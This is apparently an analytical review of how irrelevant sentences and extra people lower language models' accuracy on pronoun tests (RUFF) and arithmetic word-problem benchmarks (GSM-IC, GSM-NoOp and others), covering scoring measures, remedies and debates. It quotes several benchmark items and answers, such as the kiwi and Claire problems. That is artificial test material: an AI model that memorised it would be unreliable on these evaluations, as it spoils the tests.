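Llama-2-70B scored 37%, but it tracked the accountant on that share of items only if it got all the others wrong, for example by always repeating the taxpayer's pronoun. If it instead chose evenly among the four pronouns on the other items, it tracked the accountant on only 16% of items, by the formula used earlier for the score of 64%.

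Items with five distractors are difficult for several reasons. "Their" is the most recent pronoun, it occurs at least five times while "her" occurs once, and the introduction is much further away. With one distractor, each pronoun typically occurs once and the text is only a sentence longer. So the 34-point drop with one distractor is better evidence that a competing pronoun misleads models than the lower scores with more distractors are.

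The scoring method may partly explain why encoder-only models recover. Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026) found a similar curve with *GRUFF*, a German version of the test, and suggest that pseudo-log-likelihoods contribute to it. The earlier pronouns could be one reason. Putting "her" in the blank helps the model predict the "her" in the introduction when that word is hidden, and no other pronoun in the passage does. With one distractor, putting "their" in the blank likewise helps the model predict the hidden "their". With five, the other four already make that word easy to predict, so "their" in the blank adds little to the score. Extra distractors could then favour the correct answer for reasons unrelated to how well the model follows the story.

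### Which wrong pronoun the models choose

RUFF has no filler control, so a drop in accuracy could mean either that the model failed to retain the accountant's pronoun through the extra text or that it repeated the taxpayer's pronoun. Gautam and colleagues tried to distinguish the two by examining the wrong answers.

They first recorded which pronoun each model preferred for a task sentence with no context at all. Suppose that for the accountant's charges this is "his". When the introduction has "her" and the distractors have "their", each wrong answer suggests a different cause:

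- "Their" is a distraction error, because it repeats the distractor's pronoun.
- "His" is a bias error, because the model has gone back to its context-free preference.
- "Xyr" is neither.

If the taxpayer's pronoun is also "his", a wrong "his" could be a distraction error or a bias error, and the answer alone doesn't show which. Gautam and colleagues reasonably left these cases out, but this means their results don't cover them. Since every model leans towards he/him/his, the excluded items must mostly be those with a masculine distractor. In those items, the distractor and the model's preference favour the same wrong answer, so models may well do worst on them.

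Between 74% and 93% of the remaining errors were distraction or bias errors. The lower figure is not far above the 67% expected if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong pronouns. In decoder-only models, however, the share of distraction errors rose with each added distractor and levelled off just below 85%, far above the 33% expected from an even spread. If these models had merely lost the accountant's pronoun and defaulted to the one they usually produce, they would have made mostly bias errors.

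The encoder-only models showed the opposite trend. With more distractors, a smaller share of their errors repeated the distractor's pronoun and a larger share followed the context-free preference. For BERT-large, these bias errors were the largest category once there was more than one distractor. Accuracy recovered over the same range, so the number of distraction errors fell as well as their share.

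Gautam and colleagues suggest that encoder-only models can relate the two mentions of the accountant more directly because they read in both directions, and that training on the next word may make decoder-only models more likely to repeat recent words. Their experiment does not test either explanation, and they also scored the two types of model differently. A distraction error also does not prove that the model kept track of the accountant's pronoun throughout. The model could have lost it and used the nearest pronoun instead, in which case a filler sentence would also have caused errors, but of another kind.

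### The first-pronoun rule

In RUFF the introduction always comes before the distractors, so the first pronoun in the text is always the correct answer. A program that copied it would score 100% with any number of distractors. Gautam and colleagues point this out, and advise against training models on RUFF or showing them solved examples from it, since either could teach them to copy the first pronoun.

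The table shows how several simple rules would score on RUFF and on a version with one distractor placed before the introduction.

| Rule | No distractor | Distractor after introduction (RUFF) | Distractor before introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first pronoun | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Copy the last pronoun | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Copy the pronoun after "accountant" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always choose he/him/his | 25% | 25% | 25% |

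A low score on RUFF is therefore easier to interpret than a high one. Llama-2-70B's 37% shows that it neither consistently tracked the accountant nor consistently copied the first pronoun. MosaicBERT's 87% could come from tracking or from favouring whoever the text mentions first. The model had no RUFF examples to learn this from, but it might have picked it up from ordinary writing, where the first person mentioned is often the main character.

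Mixing both orders in one test would expose a model that relies on either position, but not one that follows the rule in the third row, which is to find the word "accountant" in the introduction and copy the pronoun that follows. Catching that model would require introductions in which somebody else's pronoun comes directly after "accountant", and such sentences would be harder to keep unambiguous.

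Word association is a smaller problem here than in Winograd schemas. In one task sentence, a janitor warns people off a wet floor, and the blank stands for the person who would otherwise have to mop it again. Gautam and colleagues note that "janitor" is much more strongly associated with "mop" than "child" is, so a model could connect the blank to the janitor by association. But the association doesn't reveal the janitor's pronoun, which the model still has to get from the introduction. Copying is easier because the blank always needs the same grammatical form as the introduction, so a model never has to turn "her" into "she".

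### Newer models

The 2024 study tested models released between about 2019 and 2023. Later studies still find that mentioning a second person causes errors in newer models.

Mewes and colleagues tested seven models in German, including Llama-3.3-70B. German gives a model more help than English because the article and the noun usually show gender as well. In "Die Tierärztin sagte, dass ___ an Wochenenden nicht arbeitet" ("The vet said that ___ doesn't work at weekends"), the words for "the vet" are feminine, so the answer "sie" ("she") follows from the task sentence alone. Given only the task sentence, all the models chose the right pronoun almost every time for masculine and feminine nouns. Accuracy fell sharply when the text also contained an introduction and distractors. Averaged over the seven models and zero to five distractors, it was 67% for the masculine pronoun and 63% for the feminine.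 Three annotators filled in 600 items without a mistake.

This result makes forgetting a less likely explanation. In English, the accountant's pronoun appears only in the introduction, and each distractor moves it further from the blank. In German, the models had a reliable cue a few words before the blank, and they used it successfully when no other person was present. Llama-3.3-70B repeated the distractor's pronoun in 72% of its errors with one distractor and 84% with five. Most of the encoder-only models' errors also repeated the distractor's pronoun. For the German model GBERT-base, the share was 86% with one distractor, 95% with two and 83% with five. The introduction still came first in every item, so the first-pronoun rule would score 100% on this test too.

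*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) studied ten decoder-only models from the Llama-3.1, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 families, with up to 72 billion parameters. It used RUFF items with at most one distractor, some of them arranged so that each of three possible causes would produce a different answer. For example, a technician, whom models associate with "he", is introduced with the pronoun "they", and a customer is then referred to as "she". A model that uses the pronoun the technician was introduced with answers "they", one that repeats the latest pronoun answers "she", and one that follows the stereotype answers "he".

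Trinley and colleagues copied internal activity from one prompt into another and recorded how the probabilities of the three pronouns changed. They then fitted a formula that predicts these probabilities from a weighted combination of the three answers. The similarity between the predicted and recorded probabilities ranged from 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 means identical. For Qwen2.5-7B, removing the latest pronoun and the stereotype from the formula lowered the similarity from 0.915 to 0.700, while removing the connection to the introduction left it at 0.915. They conclude that most of the models rely mainly on recency and stereotype.

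The evidence for this varies between models. For OLMo-2-32B, removing both recency and stereotype only lowered the similarity from 0.991 to 0.980, so the formula hardly distinguishes the explanations for this model. The introduction also came first in these items, so the first-pronoun rule would give the same answer that Trinley and colleagues attribute to a connection with the technician.

Writing out some working does not reliably solve the problem. In the 2024 study, Gautam and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the instructions for Flan-T5-XXL, and its accuracy fell. The model often wrote just an answer as its working, and sometimes gave a different one at the end. In *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models*, Gautam (2026) tested six open models that had learned to reason at length. DeepSeek had trained these models, which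 have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on worked solutions from its reasoning model R1, mostly in mathematics, programming and logic. Gautam compared each model with the version from before this training on RUFF and four other pronoun tests.

Accuracy rose by an average of 31% in relative terms, which would raise a score of 50% to about 65%. One distractor still lowered accuracy. On the RUFF items with a distractor, most of the retrained models did only slightly better than choosing at random between the right pronoun and the distractor's.

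Better instruction-following may also explain some of the improvement. Five of the six original models had not been trained to follow instructions, and some of their answers were not pronouns at all. The sixth, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, already had this training, and it did worse on the clean RUFF problems after training on R1's solutions. Among the Qwen models, ordinary instruction training improved RUFF results more than training on R1's solutions did. Gautam read the working for 116 answers that had changed from wrong to right and judged 78% of it plausible. Some of the plausible working still relied on sentence position or stereotypes about names and occupations.

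In three of Gautam's other tests, the model must identify whom a pronoun refers to, as in Winograd schemas. Accuracy on these was about 20 points higher than on the pronoun fidelity tests. In one item, a janitor warns a child about a wet floor so that "his work" would not be undone, and the model must say whose work it is. Nearly all these items involve at least two people, and none has a version without the second person, so the tests measure how well models choose between people but not how much the extra person reduces accuracy.

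Most of the RUFF results also depend on comparing probabilities, which may not predict what a model would write. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, scored six open models on three pronoun datasets, using both probabilities and generated text, and the two methods disagreed on 20.2% of items. People who read 2,400 of the generated texts found that models often avoided the pronoun by repeating the person's name or occupation. A model that writes "the accountant's charges" has made no mistake, but RUFF's scoring forces it to choose one of four pronouns. Subramonian and colleagues could use only the RUFF items without distractors, because their automatic check took the first pronoun in the generated text and could not determine whether it referred to the accountant or the taxpayer.

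All of these studies used models with public weights. Gautam and colleagues avoided commercial systems partly to keep the test items out of future training data. None of the later studies tested a leading commercial model from 2025 or 2026, and there seem to be no public RUFF results for such models.

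## An extra person in arithmetic word problems

In the pronoun tests, mentioning a second person adds a pronoun that a model may wrongly repeat. In an arithmetic problem, it usually adds a number, and the model's written working can show whether the model used that number in its calculation.

Many tests of this kind start from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. People wrote the problems individually instead of filling in templates. The solutions take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every problem. By January 2025 the leading models were scoring about 95%, and some of the remaining errors were due to flaws in the problems. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked 300 of the problems for *Do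 Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* and discarded 26 as contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise flawed, including one that mentions ten cattle stalls and, a sentence later, twenty.

### Claire's father and Maria's neighbour

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a distractor test called GSM-IC from 100 GSM8K problems. They chose problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, which should have removed most of the flawed ones. They inserted one irrelevant sentence just before the question in each problem. They varied this sentence to produce 58,052 altered problems and used a random sample of 4,000. Most of their results are for OpenAI's code-davinci-002.

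They compared several ways of prompting the model. In three of them, the prompt contains one solved example followed by the new problem. In chain-of-thought prompting, the example's solution is a few sentences of working. In least-to-most prompting, the solution splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them in turn. In program prompting, the solution is a short Python program, and the computer runs the program the model writes for the new problem. A fourth method has no example, only the instruction "Let's think step by step".

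In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. Claire is 20 − 2 = 18, so Jessica is 18 + 6 = 24. Shi and colleagues added that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times Jessica's age. The answer is still 24, because the first two facts determine it. Jessica was 4 twenty years ago, so the father would have been 12 then and 14 when Claire was born. That is odd, but it is no reason to change Jessica's age.

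With each of the three kinds of example, the model solved the original problem and failed the altered one. The chain of thought subtracted 6 from 20 and gave 14. The program correctly set Claire's age to 18, but subtracted 6 instead of adding it and printed 12. The least-to-most working went through a long series of equations about the father's age and ended at 2.

Another problem is about Maria, who buys an $8 bar of soap every two months. In a year she needs 12 / 2 = 6 bars, which cost $48. The distractor is that Maria's neighbour buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months. When the problem included this distractor, the model gave three different wrong answers.

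| Method | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 8 × 12 | $96 |
| Least-to-most | 8 × 10 = 80, then 80 × 12 | $960 |
| Program | 8 × (2 × 12) | $192 |

Only the least-to-most answer clearly mixes up the two people. In it, Maria buys soap every 10 months, which is the neighbour's interval. The other two calculations never use the 10. One leaves out that a bar lasts two months, and the other multiplies by two instead of dividing. An added sentence can therefore lead to an error even when the calculation doesn't use its number, so the accuracy drop on GSM-IC doesn't measure how often the model confused one person with another.

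In another problem, Lucy has $65 in the bank, deposits $15 and withdraws $4, which leaves $76. When Shi and colleagues added that her mother's monthly rent is $10, the model subtracted the rent from Lucy's balance and answered $66 with all three methods.

The rent example also shows why distractors about relatives need checking for validity. Families share money, so a reader might wonder whether Lucy pays her mother's rent, although nothing in the problem suggests it. Shi and colleagues took particular care with such sentences and checked all the additions by hand. They also reworded some questions. One originally asked how many cherry saplings "she" has left, meaning Kim. After they added a sentence about Kim's mother planting potatoes, "she" could have meant either person, so they changed it to "Kim". These precautions make most GSM-IC distractors easier to defend than those in GSM-NoOp,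 a later test whose added clauses describe the same objects that the problem counts.

### Topic, names and numbers

Shi and colleagues independently varied three features of the added sentence, the first of which is its topic. In a problem about Jeanne, who needs tickets for fairground rides, an in-topic sentence gives the distance somebody rides to the bus station, and an off-topic sentence gives somebody's shoe size.

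The second feature is whether the new person's description contains a name from the problem. "Jeanne's neighbour" does, but "Ada" doesn't. The third is whether the added number is in range, meaning within a factor of ten of some number in the problem or its solution. Jeanne needs 5 + 4 + 4 = 13 tickets and has 5, so 8 is in range and 5,000 is not. In one version the neighbour rides 8 kilometres, which matches the 8 tickets Jeanne still has to buy, so a model that just repeated the neighbour's number would pass.

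The table shows the percentage accuracy for each kind of sentence. It includes results for text-davinci-003, a related model with more training in following instructions.

| Added sentence | Chain of thought, code-davinci-002 | Least-to-most, code-davinci-002 | Chain of thought, text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean problem) | 95.0 | 94.0 | 80.0 |
| In topic | 63.1 | 70.8 | 63.3 |
| Off topic | 80.7 | 83.4 | 72.9 |
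| Name overlaps | 68.3 | 77.0 | 68.7 |
| Name doesn't overlap | 76.6 | 78.2 | 68.1 |
| Number in range | 70.2 | 77.2 | 67.2 |
| Number out of range | 74.6 | 77.8 | 69.6 |

Topic matters most, making a difference of between 10 and 18 points in every column. For code-davinci-002 with chain-of-thought prompting, an overlapping name lowers the score by another 8.3 points. The model may sometimes attach the neighbour's number to Jeanne because both descriptions contain "Jeanne", which would explain the drop. The comparison is fairly clean, since the same sentences appear with both kinds of name and differ by only a word or so. But the effect shrinks to 1.2 points with least-to-most prompting and disappears for text-davinci-003. The evidence that a shared name makes models mix people up is therefore much weaker than the evidence that a sentence on the same topic misleads them.

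GSM-IC also can't isolate the effect of the extra person, because nearly all the added sentences mention one. Doing so would require a filler sentence as a control, such as "The bus station is 8 kilometres away", which has the same topic and number but mentions nobody. GSM-DC, a later set of synthetic problems, lets testers control the irrelevant facts much more closely.

### Micro, macro and normalised accuracy

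Each of the 100 base problems has many altered versions, and there are two natural ways to average over them. Let *c*(*p*) be 1 if the model answers the altered problem *p* correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Then

micro accuracy = (sum of *c*(*p*) over all altered problems) / (number of altered problems)

macro accuracy = (sum over base problems of the product of *c*(*p*) over all versions of that problem) / (number of base problems)

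The product is 1 only if the model answers every version of a base problem correctly, so macro accuracy is the share of base problems that the model solves whichever sentence the tester adds. With chain-of-thought prompting, code-davinci-002 had a micro accuracy of 72.4% and a macro accuracy of 6.0%.

These figures are compatible if the model handles distraction much better on some base problems than on others. The sample of 4,000 contains about 40 versions of each base problem. If the model had an independent 72.4% chance on each version, it would get all 40 right with probability 0.724⁴⁰, or about two in a million, and macro accuracy would be practically zero. The actual 6% means that the errors cluster by base problem, though the clustering need not be strong. The model would produce the same two figures if it got every version of six problems right and averaged 70.6% on the other 94.

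Macro accuracy is a severe measure. A model that was right 97% of the time on every version of a problem would get all 40 right only about 30% of the time (0.97⁴⁰), and it would need about 98.3% to have an even chance. The result also depends on how many versions the tester writes. When Shi and colleagues counted only the in-topic sentences, which are more distracting, macro accuracy rose from 6.0% to 10.2% because the model had fewer versions of each problem to get wrong.

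Micro accuracy thus measures performance on a typical distractor, as Jia and Liang's AddOneSent does, while macro accuracy measures performance on the most damaging of about 40, as their AddSent does. The two measures can rank methods differently. With text-davinci-003, least-to-most prompting had a higher micro accuracy than chain-of-thought prompting (76.3% against 68.4%) but a lower macro accuracy (5% against 9%), so it made fewer errors, but they were spread over more of the base problems.

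Shi and colleagues also divide each accuracy by the accuracy on clean problems:

normalised accuracy = accuracy with distractors / accuracy on clean problems

Chain-of-thought prompting has a normalised accuracy of 76.2% (72.4 / 95.0). The prompt with no solved example fell from 44.0% to 29.0%, a normalised accuracy of 65.9%. It is more fragile by this measure, but it lost fewer percentage points (15.0 against 22.6). Both measures are legitimate, so calling one method "more robust" is ambiguous unless the measure is specified.

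The choice of base problems may exaggerate the drop. Chain-of-thought prompting solved 95% of them but only 60.3% of a wider GSM8K sample, because Shi and colleagues kept problems that their methods had already solved. Some of these successes were probably narrow, and any change to the text might have turned them into failures. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) found that irrelevant text can greatly reduce accuracy on some questions while barely changing the average. They put about 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of meaningless invented words before exam questions and asked each question many times, with the models' reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. On the exam collection MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell by only 2.1 points, because improvements on some questions cancelled most of the losses on others. On the tenth of questions that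 suffered most, accuracy fell by 26.2 points, even after they subtracted an estimate of the random variation between runs. GPT-5.5's average rose by 0.3 points, while its accuracy on the worst tenth fell by 10.0.

A test using only questions the model had already answered correctly would record those losses and miss most of the gains. It would still show that the model is unstable, but part of the accuracy drop would come from how the questions were selected, and that part is weak evidence about the effect of the distractor's meaning.

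### Instructions, examples and voting

Shi and colleagues tried three remedies. One was to start the prompt with an instruction that includes the words "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." Another was to add a distractor to the solved example. In the original, Elsa has 5 apples and Anna has 2 more than Elsa, so together they have 12. The new version also mentions Liz, who has 4 peaches, and the solution leaves her out. The third was to have the model solve each problem 20 times, with some randomness, and take the most common answer.

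The table gives micro accuracy for code-davinci-002 in per cent, with macro accuracy in brackets.

| Method | No remedy | Instruction | Distractor in the example | Vote over 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 72.4 (6) | 77.8 (15) | 76.8 (14) | 88.1 (30) |
| Least-to-most | 77.5 (18) | 80.6 (25) | 80.7 (28) | 93.4 (45) |
| Program | 54.4 (5) | 56.7 (6) | 62.2 (9) | 74.6 (13) |

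Voting helped most. It raised the accuracy of chain-of-thought prompting by 15.7 points on the altered problems but by only one point on the clean ones, where there was little room for improvement. It raised the accuracy of the prompt without an example by 35 points on the altered problems and 32 on the clean ones, so most of that gain was unrelated to distraction.

Voting works only if the model's wrong answers vary or are in the minority. If a model always added up every number in the text, it would make the same mistake all 20 times, and voting would not help. So on the problems that voting corrected, the distractor made the right answer less likely without making the model settle on one particular wrong answer. Even with voting, more than half of the base problems had at least one version that misled the model.

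Shi and colleagues also report that, with both chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting, at least one of the 20 samples was correct for 99.7% of the problems. A model with only a 25% chance of being right on each attempt would have the same chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.75²⁰ is about 99.7%. The distractor therefore almost never prevented the model from producing the right answer at least once, but this result doesn't show that the model could tell which of its answers was right.

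The effect of the instruction is harder to interpret. It doesn't say which sentence to ignore, so a model that could not tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones should gain nothing from it. This suggests that some of the original errors were failures of performance and not of competence, in Millière and Rathkopf's terms: the model could recognise the sentence as irrelevant but did not ignore it by default. A plausible reason is that nearly every number in a school exercise is there to be used. A pupil who has done hundreds of these exercises might also try to use the neighbour's 10 months. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information lowered the scores of some children and adults, but they did not test people on GSM-IC, so there is no human score for comparison.

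But the instruction recovered only 5.4 of the 22.6 points that chain-of-thought prompting had lost. If the default were the whole explanation, telling the model it could ignore irrelevant facts should have removed most of the drop. The instruction also makes the test easier by warning the model that some of the information may be irrelevant, which users rarely do.

Solved examples are a less dependable remedy than the table suggests. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports a test of Llama-2 models that added irrelevant numbers to a growing share of the examples but kept the solutions correct. On the harder of two sets of word problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.5% with clean examples and 28.2% when every example contained an irrelevant number. The 13-billion-parameter model's score stayed at about 56%, and the 70-billion-parameter model's rose slightly, from 53.4%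 to 55.9%. The smallest model may have copied the irrelevant numbers in the examples without learning to ignore them, though the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

### Later models and remedies

Both models in Shi and colleagues' study are several generations old, and later evidence is more mixed. For *BanglaMATH*, Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025) collected about 1,700 problems in Bangla from school materials for grades 6 to 8. For 60 of these, they wrote versions with one, two, three and four distractors, each distractor containing one number. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, the two models that had done best on the whole collection. Accuracy fell by about 20% with two distractors, and DeepSeek V3 did worse than Gemini with three or four. They prompted the models to give only the answer, which may have made the distractors harder to ignore.

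With 60 problems, a fall of this size is ten or twelve answers, and one of the published examples is a reason for caution. Mintu and Sentu have toy cars. If Sentu gave Mintu two, they would have equal numbers, but Sentu takes two from Mintu instead and then has twice as many as Mintu. Mintu therefore began with 10 and Sentu with 14. Gemini answered the clean problem correctly. When the problem also stated that there were fewer than 25 cars in total, Gemini changed its answer to 6 and 10, which is wrong because Sentu would end up with 12 cars and Mintu with 4.

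The change looks like distraction but could be ordinary variation between runs, because Gemini also gives 6 and 10 in a separate list of answers to the clean problem. The official answer in that list mistakenly swaps the two people, giving Sentu 10 cars and Mintu 14. The added sentence is also a doubtful distractor, because the total number of cars is relevant to how many each person had, even though adding it doesn't change the answer.

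Al Nazi, Dipta and Kar (2026), in *DAGGER*, ran a much larger test in Bangla, with 3,685 altered problems, and compared three kinds of distractor:

- a number for the same sort of object that belongs to another person or situation
- a different property of an object already in the problem, such as its weight when the question is about its price
- an event that has no effect, such as a purchase that somebody planned but never made

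They wrote one version of each kind for every clean problem and kept nearly all of them after checking, so the three groups are closely comparable. Numbers belonging to someone or something else caused the most errors. Depending on the type of model, error rates were 46–94% for these distractors, 24–81% for other properties and 27–86% for events without effect. This supports the idea that models have particular trouble keeping track of which number belongs to whom. It doesn't isolate the effect of the extra person, however, because these distractors also share their type of object with the question, and in GSM-IC a shared topic mattered more than a shared name. The main comparison used small models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters.

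Several newer remedies have the model select the relevant facts before it calculates. An early version, *R³ Prompting* (2023), has the model pick out the key sentences and then solve the problem. *GSM-Noise* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on school problems altered to resemble real users' messy questions. The noise made open models such as Llama and Qwen less accurate, but it affected closed commercial models less. Tidying up the problem before solving it improved the models' results by 2–12% when they were prompted to do so, by 4–13% after training on examples, and by 3–25% after reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training rewards the successful ones. Messy questions differ from clean ones in more than their distractors, so these gains don't measure resistance to distractors alone.

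Al Nazi and colleagues instead trained models to write out the calculation as a graph. Each quantity in the problem becomes a node labeled as relevant or as a distractor, and a program then computes the answer from the nodes that lead to it. For 12-billion-parameter models, training with the labels rather than without them raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.4% on one set of problems with added distractors, but only from 76.2% to 76.8% on the same problems without distractors. After further training, the model with labels still lost 12 to 14 points when distractors were added, and numbers belonging to another person or situation remained the hardest kind of distractor.

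## Clauses that look relevant, and the dispute over whether they are

The sentences added in GSM-IC usually concern someone the question isn't about, such as Maria's neighbour or Lucy's mother, so a reader can set them aside. A *NoOp clause* is harder to dismiss because it describes the same objects being counted or priced in the problem, even though it requires no arithmetic ("no-op" is a programmers' term for an instruction that does nothing). Models have done much worse with such clauses, and researchers disagree about whether the models or the clauses are at fault.

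### The kiwi problem

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled in each one 50 times with different names and numbers. This produced 5,000 clean problems, also called GSM-Symbolic. The researchers then added a clause to the templates to make a second set, GSM-NoOp.

In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The question is how many kiwis he has, and the intended answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama-3-8B both subtracted five from Sunday's 88 and answered 185.

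Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, giving each one eight solved GSM8K problems as examples. The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of these models. The last column is normalised accuracy, the share of its clean score that a model kept.

| Model | Clean problems | With NoOp clause | Accuracy drop | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 | 22% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88.3 | 30.0 | 58.3 | 34% |
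| Llama-3-8B | 74.6 | 18.6 | 56.0 | 25% |
| Mistral-7B | 41.1 | 16.2 | 24.9 | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 | 66% |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 | 70% |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 | 83% |

The paper's widely repeated figure of a 65% drop is for Phi-3-mini. The drop is in percentage points and is measured from the model's score of 83.7% on the original GSM8K test, so it includes a 3-point difference between the model's scores on the two sets of problems without distractors.

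Mirzadeh and colleagues remark that recent models declined more than older ones. An old model with a low clean score has fewer points to lose, which explains part of the difference. But Mistral-7B, from 2023, also kept a larger share of its score than Phi-3-mini, from 2024. The strongest models don't fit the pattern, since GPT-4o and the two o1 models kept the largest shares.

GSM-NoOp's 5,000 problems come from only 100 templates, so the result rests on about 100 different clauses. If 32 of those clauses always misled GPT-4o and the rest never did, its accuracy would fall by about as much as it actually fell, so the validity of a few dozen clauses matters a great deal.

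Even o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, made striking mistakes. In one problem, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and a ream of paper at $19. The problem asks how much he should pay now, assuming that prices were 10% lower last year because of inflation. The total is $291. The model took 10% off every price and answered $261.90, which is what Liam would have paid a year earlier.

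In another problem, someone buys 10 loaves at $9 each and 10 muffins at $3 each, and plans to donate 3 of the loaves and 2 of the muffins. The question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins. The difference is $60, regardless of the donation. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39.

### Solved examples in the prompt

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models may fail because their training problems contained only necessary information. If so, suitable examples in the prompt might help, and the researchers tried two kinds. One prompt contained eight versions of the same problem without the added clause, with different names and numbers and worked solutions, so the model only had to repeat the calculation with new numbers. The other contained eight different GSM-NoOp problems, each with a solution that ignored the added clause.

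They report the results for four small open models, in per cent:

| Problems and examples | Phi-3-medium | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, standard examples | 82.5 | 74.6 | 8.2 | 41.1 |
| NoOp, standard examples | 29.4 | 18.6 | 4.7 | 16.2 |
| NoOp, clean versions of the same problem | 30.2 | 19.6 | 48.3 | 62.5 |
| NoOp, other NoOp problems | 22.6 | 19.2 | 3.1 | 14.5 |

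The clean versions hardly helped Phi-3-medium and Llama-3-8B, but they greatly helped the two weaker models. Mirzadeh and colleagues call this notable but don't explain it. The weaker models probably copied the calculation in the examples and put in the new numbers, which gives the right answer because that calculation has no step for the added clause. Gemma-2B solved only 8.2% of the clean problems, so it is unlikely to have worked out 48.3% of the altered ones itself.

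So the two weaker models seem to have passed by matching a pattern. To use the clause, Phi-3-medium and Llama-3-8B had to deviate from a calculation they had just seen eight times. Their deviation counts against the view that models imitate the most similar solution they have seen, unless solutions from training influenced them more than the ones in the prompt.

The examples with NoOp clauses are a better test of whether the models merely misunderstood what kind of question they faced. A reader who has seen eight solutions in a row that don't use a clause should realise that the test includes unnecessary facts. Yet no model gained even one point, and Phi-3-medium lost almost seven. The paper doesn't give these results for GPT-4o or the o1 models, which might have made better use of the hint.

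### The conclusion about pattern matching

Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that current models do not reason formally. They think a model searches for problems and solution steps that resemble those in its training data and imitates them. They accept that this is more than memorising wording, since the patterns can be abstract. They suggest that models subtract the small kiwis because similar training problems required subtraction. They also found that models often turned a "discount" into a multiplication, whatever the context.

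They add that neither solved examples nor fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task) would easily fix the weakness. Their evidence on fine-tuning is indirect. They trained one model on problems with one extra *necessary* clause and tested it on problems with two, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on NoOp clauses would help.

The *Los Angeles Times* column *These Apple researchers just showed that AI bots can't think* (2024) printed the kiwi problem for readers to try, and congratulated those who answered 190 on doing as well as the average grade-school child. But Mirzadeh and colleagues report no human scores on GSM-NoOp, so their results don't show how many children or adults would answer 185.

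### The pragmatic objection

In October 2024, the month the paper appeared, a blog post called *The grice that damned LLMs* objected that 185 could be a sensible answer to the kiwi problem. The title alludes to the philosopher Paul Grice, who described conversation as a cooperative activity governed by maxims. His maxim of relation is "Be relevant". Listeners assume that speakers follow it, so when a remark seems irrelevant, they look for a reason for it. If a guest asks for coffee and the host replies that the shop is open until nine, the guest concludes that there is no coffee in the house. Pragmatics is the study of such inferences.

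In Oliver's case, the argument starts from the questioner's choice to mention five small kiwis. A cooperative questioner mentions only what bears on the question. Size can affect how many kiwis Oliver has only if small ones don't count, perhaps because he throws them away. So the questioner must want them left out. The word "but" encourages this inference by suggesting that the clause limits what came before.

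The argument has some force, but it depends on an assumption that is not in the problem. Small kiwis are still kiwis, and Oliver still has them. In most harvests, much of the fruit is a bit smaller than average, so a rule excluding such fruit would presumably remove some of Friday's and Saturday's kiwis too.

It is also too strict to require every detail in a story to affect the answer. In *DIMSUM*, Sharma, Barman and colleagues (2025) draw on a linguistic theory of how the clauses in a text relate to one another. They classify the kiwi clause as *Background*, which adds detail without moving the story forward. One sign is the change from an action ("picks") to a state ("were"). They contrast the clause with a GSM-IC sentence giving the shoe size of Lucy's brother, which is unrelated to anything else in the problem. On this account, the questioner can mention the small kiwis as part of the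 story without wanting anyone to subtract them, so a reader can answer 190 and still assume that the questioner was following Grice's maxim.

Sharma and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B label the relations between the clauses of the kiwi problem, then gave the labels to other models along with the question, and all of them now answered correctly. *The grice that damned LLMs* reports that ChatGPT also gave the correct answer, 190, after a warning that such tests may include irrelevant information meant to mislead. Both results suggest that models can ignore the clause when they know its role. But they are weak evidence of what the models would do unaided, because the labels and the warning nearly give away the trick.

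The conventions of school exercises make the answer 185 even harder to interpret. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review from mathematics education, describes how pupils learn the "rules of the game", turn a problem's numbers and keywords straight into an equation, and stop asking whether the result makes sense. A pupil with this habit would subtract the five kiwis without considering what the questioner meant. So 185 could come from a thoughtful guess about the questioner's intentions or from a shortcut that uses every number.

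The model's answer to the inflation problem is harder to defend on pragmatic grounds. A reader who assumes the 10% matters might decide, despite the wording, that the listed prices are last year's, which would raise today's total to about $323 (291 / 0.9). The model lowered the prices instead, and no sensible reading of what Liam should pay now gives $261.90.

### An audit of the clauses

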